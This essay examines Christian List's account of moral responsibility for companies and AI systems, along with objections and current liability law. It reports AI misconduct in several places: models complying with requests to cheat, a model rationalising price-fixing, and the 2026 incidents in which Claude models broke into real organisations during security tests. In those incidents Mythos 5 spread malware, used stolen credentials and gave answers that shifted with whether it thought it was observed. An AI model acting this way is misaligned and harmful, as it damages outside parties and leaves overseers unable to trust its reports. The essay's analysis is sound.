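List thinks that a well-organised company can meet these conditions too. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department that judge what the company may do, and procedures that make it act on those judgements. Pettit calls such an entity "conversable", meaning that we can challenge what it does by giving it reasons, and it can give reasons in return. Dogs and rivers are not conversable, even though we can train a dog or divert a river.

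A referee of List's paper suggested that a company is conversable only because its members are. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. He needs this reply because machines have no members who could make them conversable. He describes two ways to build this responsiveness into a machine. Engineers could program moral rules, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but nobody knows how to write down all of morality. Or they could train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. In 2021 he did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed.

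The moral agency condition requires an agent to make moral judgements and to respond to them. The second requirement is now the more important one, because language models can produce moral reasons on request. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and language models follow instructions to cheat. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people. When an instruction asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. In a second task, where participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with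 about 60% of such requests. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

These models are well behind today's, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Their reactions to reminders are more informative about conversability. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly cheated after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and also after being told that a false report is a form of dishonesty. All four usually stopped only when the researchers added an explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions. A conversable agent would have responded to the reasons in the reminders, but the models seemed to respond to the order instead. The failure was not general, however, since in the tax task every model except Llama gave mostly honest reports after reminders placed in the same position.

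The human results also suggest that an organisation loses a check on dishonest managers when it replaces staff with machines, because a manager with human subordinates has to find someone willing to go along. In the die-roll task people did not ask machines for more cheating than they asked of other people, and in the tax task the difference was small. But the same requests would lead to more cheating if machines refused less often than people.

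Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because of its history. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that people's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. If someone brainwashes a woman into having exactly the values that her colleague developed over a lifetime, the two may now think and act alike, but only the colleague is autonomous in acting on those values. On this argument, a robot's makers give it its values much as the brainwasher gave the woman hers.

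List's three conditions describe only what an agent is like now, so they do not take this difference into account. He could answer that parents and schools also give children values they did not choose. But parents usually leave a child some room to question and outgrow what she learns, and they rarely shape her values to serve a customer. The objection is therefore strong against a machine that cannot revise the goals its makers gave it, and would be weaker against one that could examine its values and reject some of them. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply, though, that the makers had also chosen the standards the machine used to examine its values.

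### Whether blame requires feeling

Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in his work on autonomous weapons. He argues that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the officer who ordered its use. He also argues that we cannot blame the weapon, because we cannot punish it. Punishment is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer, and a machine cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons for the foreseeable future.

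A company cannot suffer in the ordinary sense either, yet courts fine companies and regulators withdraw their licences. If this counts as holding a company responsible, Sparrow's requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer seems too strict. His argument could still be defended for machines, while allowing us to blame companies, if blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel that it has done wrong. A company might be able to feel this through its people, when a manager acting in her role takes the company's point of view and is painfully aware that "we did wrong". An AI system has no members to feel this on its behalf, so on this view List's parallel between companies and machines applies to agency but not to blame.

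Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needs no feelings. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot with every capacity for moral agency except those that require consciousness, and argues that it would lack nothing essential. The robot could act on beliefs and desires, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why an act is wrong. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. Similarly, we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we do not know what its suffering is like. If the robot hurt someone, it could explain why this was wrong and offer compensation.

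Semler admits that no such agent exists yet and that the people in her examples are all conscious, so the examples cannot prove that understanding is possible without any experience. She also expects resistance from those whose theories of responsibility centre on emotion. Her argument supports List's claim that moral agency does not require consciousness. It does less to show what the point would be of resenting a robot that could explain perfectly what it did wrong but felt nothing about it.

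Part of the dispute is over what "responsibility" means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) observes that Sparrow asks whether AI systems can deserve punishment, while Kiener uses the word to mean a duty to explain and justify what one did. A conversable machine without feelings could meet that duty and still be unsuitable for punishment. *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that there is a larger obstacle than lack of feeling. Machines are not vulnerable to blame, but modern organisations often protect their human staff from it too, by spreading decisions so widely that hardly anyone has to face the people who were harmed.

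### The break-ins of 2026

A recent case shows how the roles and conditions apply. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September. These incidents are separate from the one involving UK government testers. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the tests wrongly. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

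Nobody played the enacting role, since no one at Anthropic knew at the time that its models were attacking real businesses. Anthropic authorised the tests and ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products, which is normal for such tests. It also designed the models, and an outside partner designed the tests. Both companies appear to have been careless. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it concedes that its checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

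A human security tester who carried on despite clear signs that the target was real would be guilty of something worse than a faulty set-up. If nobody at either company is to blame for that additional wrong, there may be a gap in Himmelreich's sense, but only in blame. Anthropic has notified the affected organisations and publicly explained what happened, and there is a company to pay for any damage.

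The models differ in how close they come to meeting List's conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which is some evidence that it responds to the right kind of reason. An unreleased research model persuaded itself that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped at once. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped only by luck.

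Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. It said repeatedly that everything was simulated. In reruns, Anthropic edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous that this was not a simulation.

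List's knowledge condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information, and Mythos 5 arguably had that. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In the model's defence, the people in charge had told it that the exercise was not real, and a soldier who believed the same about live ammunition would have some excuse. The source of the bias also matters. A person who believes what suits her is usually at fault, but if training produced the model's bias, Hakli and Mäkelä would say that its makers are at fault. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and could not identify a single one.

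Mythos 5 also did badly as a partner in conversation. Its answers about possible harm were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them. We cannot rely on the reasons such an agent gives when we challenge it with our own. Anthropic made the mistake of relying on such reasons in July, when it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. It has since agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its transcripts and staff, much as people investigating a company would want to see its files as well as question its directors.

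## What List would have the law do

List would have regulators settle who would be responsible for harm before it happens, as a condition of letting a company or a machine operate, rather than leaving the question to a lawsuit afterward.

List starts with companies. He proposes that regulators let a powerful organisation operate in a high-stakes setting only if its structures make it fit to be held responsible for what it does. To get its legal status and licence, it would have to show that it meets his three conditions: moral agency, knowledge and control.

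List's rule for machines is looser than his rule for companies, which must themselves be fit to be held responsible. He would have regulators allow an autonomous AI system into a high-stakes setting only if there are arrangements that make the system itself fit to be held responsible for its actions or, failing that, make its legal representatives fit to take full responsibility for them.

Almost any competent adult or well-run company could be a legal representative, because they already meet the conditions. An applicant taking this second route would have to prove the liability transfer, meaning that a particular person or company has agreed in advance to answer for whatever the system does. List leaves society to decide which settings count as high-stakes. His examples come from transport, medicine, finance and the armed forces, and he excludes machines such as robot floor cleaners, which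 pose no new kind of risk. He wants to stop people from handing a risky decision to a machine and then escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

Responsibility is of little use to a victim if the responsible party cannot pay, so List adds that a licence may have to depend on assets, financial guarantees or insurance. He also endorses the "ethical black box" proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what a machine's sensors detect and what goes on inside it, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. The comparison is a little optimistic for today's systems, because the raw activity of a large neural network is much harder to interpret than altitude and speed.

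Where nobody can realistically make a system responsible, List falls back on strict liability, as in the food industry. The owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could show they were careless or intended it. He expects this to encourage safer systems and lead owners to buy insurance. But he is uneasy about relying on strict liability alone, and says society must still decide whether to let machines without "at least a modicum of moral agency" make high-stakes decisions.

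### Coding morals or teaching them

On the first route, engineers have to build a machine that makes moral judgements, either by coding rules or by training it on examples. List knew the difficulties from a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Fisher, List and colleagues (2016) reported on the discussions in *Engineering Moral Machines*.

Utilitarianism is the simplest moral theory to code. The machine assigns a number to each affected person's welfare and chooses the action with the highest total. The report illustrates the difficulty of moral choice with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will last another hour. A machine that maximised total welfare would leave him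 there if enough people were watching, which most of us would find appalling.

List and Franz Dietrich developed a more flexible method. They represent a moral theory as a function that takes any set of available options and returns the permissible ones. They show that, for a large class of theories, this function can be generated from just two things, which are the properties of the options that matter in a given context and a ranking of sets of those properties. In Jones's case, the relevant properties might be "leaves someone in agony" and "interrupts a broadcast", and the ranking could place every option with the first property below every option without it, whatever the size of the audience. A machine could apply such a ranking to situations that no programmer had foreseen, although someone would still have to supply the ranking.

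Training avoids this problem, because the machine learns the pattern from solved moral problems, much as a program learns to recognise cancer cells. But even moral philosophers disagree about many of the solutions, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a machine trained this way may be unable to explain why its choices are moral. If engineers write the rules in formal logic, they can in principle prove that the machine's reasoning works as intended, whereas they can only test a trained system. List describes this as a trade-off between verifiability and moral adequacy.

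The leading AI companies now combine explanations with rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It uses the document in training, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. Most of the constitution explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values within firm boundaries. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

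The Dagstuhl seminar left open whether a machine needs to know why an act is right or only which acts are right. Both companies now want their models to learn the reasons, as List's idea of a conversable machine requires. But nobody can prove that a model will obey Anthropic's firm rules, because they are written in ordinary English and shape the model through training. They therefore lack the main advantage of coded constraints.

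Anthropic also asks Claude to generally prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements when they conflict, because Claude's values may be flawed. This is a sensible precaution, but it means Anthropic is not yet vouching for Claude's moral judgement. Under List's rule, a company in that position would have to take the second route and accept the liability itself.

### Da Silva's reply

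Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both routes. Doctors misdiagnose patients and sometimes injure them. A diagnostic system that did better could save many lives without being able to make moral judgements, and regulators could monitor it and take it off the market if it proved dangerous. Da Silva thinks it would be wrong to ban such a system for not being a moral agent.

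List's rule would allow it as long as someone accepted liability for it. Da Silva's more important objections are therefore to the liability transfer. Where there is a responsibility gap, strict liability still makes somebody fully liable, so the cost of a technology that benefits everyone falls on people who, by assumption, do not deserve to bear all of it. He adds that the harm could be far greater than in cases where the law now imposes strict liability, contrasting an errant military strike with large-scale errors in food quality.

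Da Silva also asks who should be liable. A company's directors are part of the company, have some control over it, and have agreed to answer for it. No one has that relationship to a medical tool that keeps learning after it is sold, because its programmers lose contact with it and the hospital cannot follow every change. If the law held the company that developed the tool liable, he argues, it would be applying ordinary corporate liability, and List's parallel between groups and machines would add nothing. Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, at least in medicine, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable for harm that was not their fault.

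List's papers in LSE Research Online, the university's repository, include no reply to Da Silva, though List had moved to Munich by then and may have replied elsewhere. His 2021 paper suggests some answers. He describes strict liability as applying even where there was no fault, so making a company pay does not imply that it did wrong. The company can insure itself and add the premium to its prices, which spreads the cost among those who benefit. The licence also helps to answer the question of who should be liable, because the system cannot operate unless the applicant finds someone willing. Da Silva anticipates such an argument and replies that the law must still identify someone who could justifiably take on the role. A developer that expects to profit from the system seems a reasonable candidate, even if this makes the solution less distinctive than List's parallel suggests.

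However, payment does not close the gap in blame that List started with. The second route ensures that victims are compensated and gives developers a reason to be careful, which may be all we can reasonably ask of the law.

No-fault insurance would compensate victims just as well. But because it pays out regardless of how anyone behaved, it gives developers less reason to be careful, unless it charges more to those with dangerous systems. If it does, developers pay for the harm their systems cause without any proof of fault, which is close to the strict liability that Da Silva rejects.

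### What the law does now

California has come close to enacting List's slogan about the algorithm. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which began as bill AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

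The law removes an excuse but does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and about whether they could have foreseen the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis considers the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A developer who took proper care and could not have foreseen the harm may therefore still defeat a negligence claim. California thus follows List's second route only partway, since its law does not reach his hardest case, in which everyone was careful.

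Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The result fits the second route, since the company was held responsible for what its machine said, but the tribunal relied on the company's own carelessness and not on strict liability.

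The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by counting software, including AI, as a product and making the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive is the closest of these laws to List's fallback, although victims still have to show that the product was defective. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the fault requirement but made claims easier to prove, so it would have followed the second route only in part.

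A referee of List's paper suggested another approach, modelled on the way employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. A court decides whether someone was negligent by comparing their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, without having to judge their character. It could judge a machine's conduct the same way. If the machine acted unreasonably while serving the purposes of whoever deployed it, that person or company would be liable, even if the machine was not a moral agent.

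List acknowledges the idea without developing it, but it would help him against Da Silva. Under it, whoever put the machine to work for their own ends should pay, but only for harm from conduct that would have been wrongful in a human being. This is roughly the harm that Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap covers.

### Should a machine be a legal person?

To pay compensation itself, a machine would need its own money, and so probably some legal standing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has such standing yet. List thinks the law could grant it one day, and he separates whether it should from whether machines matter morally.

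A university can own buildings, employ staff and sue people who break contracts. It has these rights because it needs them to teach and do research, which benefit people. List calls such rights derivative, since we can justify them without believing that the university matters in itself. Human rights are non-derivative, because we justify them by the importance of the person who holds them.

List proposes that companies and AI systems may have derivative rights and legal personhood if this serves those who matter in themselves, namely human beings and perhaps other living creatures. Lawrence Solum had already reasoned this way about free speech for machines, arguing that it would be easy to justify if it gave people useful information. In 2021 List suspected that AI systems were still too limited for legal personhood to be justified in this way, but he thought this could change.

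A 2017 European Parliament report suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" liable for the damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers only wanted to absolve themselves. List answers that legal personhood for machines would not absolve their makers, just as a company's legal personhood does not absolve its directors of their own wrongs.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) treats the comparison with corporations as less reassuring. It argues that corporate law already struggles with limited liability, which can let owners take risks at other people's expense, and that AI personhood could similarly let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". List is right that a court can hold a director and a company liable together. But shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a machine with legal personhood and no money could protect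 its owners in the same way. List's requirement of assets or insurance is essential because, without it, legal personhood could leave victims worse off than the second route does.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) nevertheless sees a case for legal personhood when an AI agent becomes so important to a fragile network that diffuse responsibility is dangerous. This is close to List's test, because it depends on the benefits of granting personhood. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that reviews of legal doctrine reach the opposite conclusion. They hold that current systems meet no principled criterion for personhood and that granting it would conflict with established principles of accountability. List can accept the first point, since his test does not require a machine to deserve personhood. The second challenges him directly, because personhood would fail his test if it made it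 harder to hold people to account.

Idaho and Utah have laws against granting legal personhood to AI. These rule out legal standing for a machine but leave people free to accept liability for it. But such bans may be easy to get around. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that existing statutes on limited liability companies let a company's operating agreement give legal force to an algorithm's decisions. An autonomous system could then direct a company without being a legal person.

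If such a firm operated in a high-stakes setting, List's rule for companies would require the whole organisation, including the algorithm, to show that it was fit to be held responsible. A practical advantage of matching rules for groups and machines is that a developer could not avoid the test by putting a machine inside a company.

### Consciousness and stronger rights

List's test covers only derivative rights. If an entity's moral status depended on how capable an agent it was, a sophisticated enough company or machine would deserve the same status as a human. List wants to avoid this conclusion without declaring that only humans count, which he considers arbitrary and unfair to animals such as the great apes.

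He therefore proposes that an entity can have non-derivative rights only if it has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that entity, or at least the potential for it. Babies and many animals meet this condition, as do patients in a coma who may recover. The condition may not be sufficient, and List does not require it for moral agency or for derivative rights. A machine could therefore be answerable for its actions without being owed rights for its own sake.

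In 2021 List thought we had very good reasons to believe that existing AI systems were not conscious. He relied on the empirical premise, drawn mainly from integrated information theory, that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information to a very high degree, with massive internal feedback of the kind found in the mammalian cortex. Companies and conventional computers have nothing like this. The progress of language models since 2021 does not by itself undermine the argument, because the condition concerns physical hardware, and a far more capable model running on conventional chips would still not meet it.

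List accepted that computers built more like brains might one day be conscious, and he included attempts to simulate a human brain among the projects that could have serious ethical implications. Including simulations fits poorly with the theory he relies on. Its leading defenders, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, because the computer would have the wrong physical structure. Someone who thinks the right kind of simulation would be conscious has less reason to be confident that today's software is not.

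List does not appear to have revised the claim. In his later paper on free will, he argues that a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and he mentions whether AI could become conscious only as one of the questions raised by the growing use of AI. Anthropic is less certain than List was in 2021. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Claude's constitution aims neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude matters morally nor to "dismiss it out of hand".
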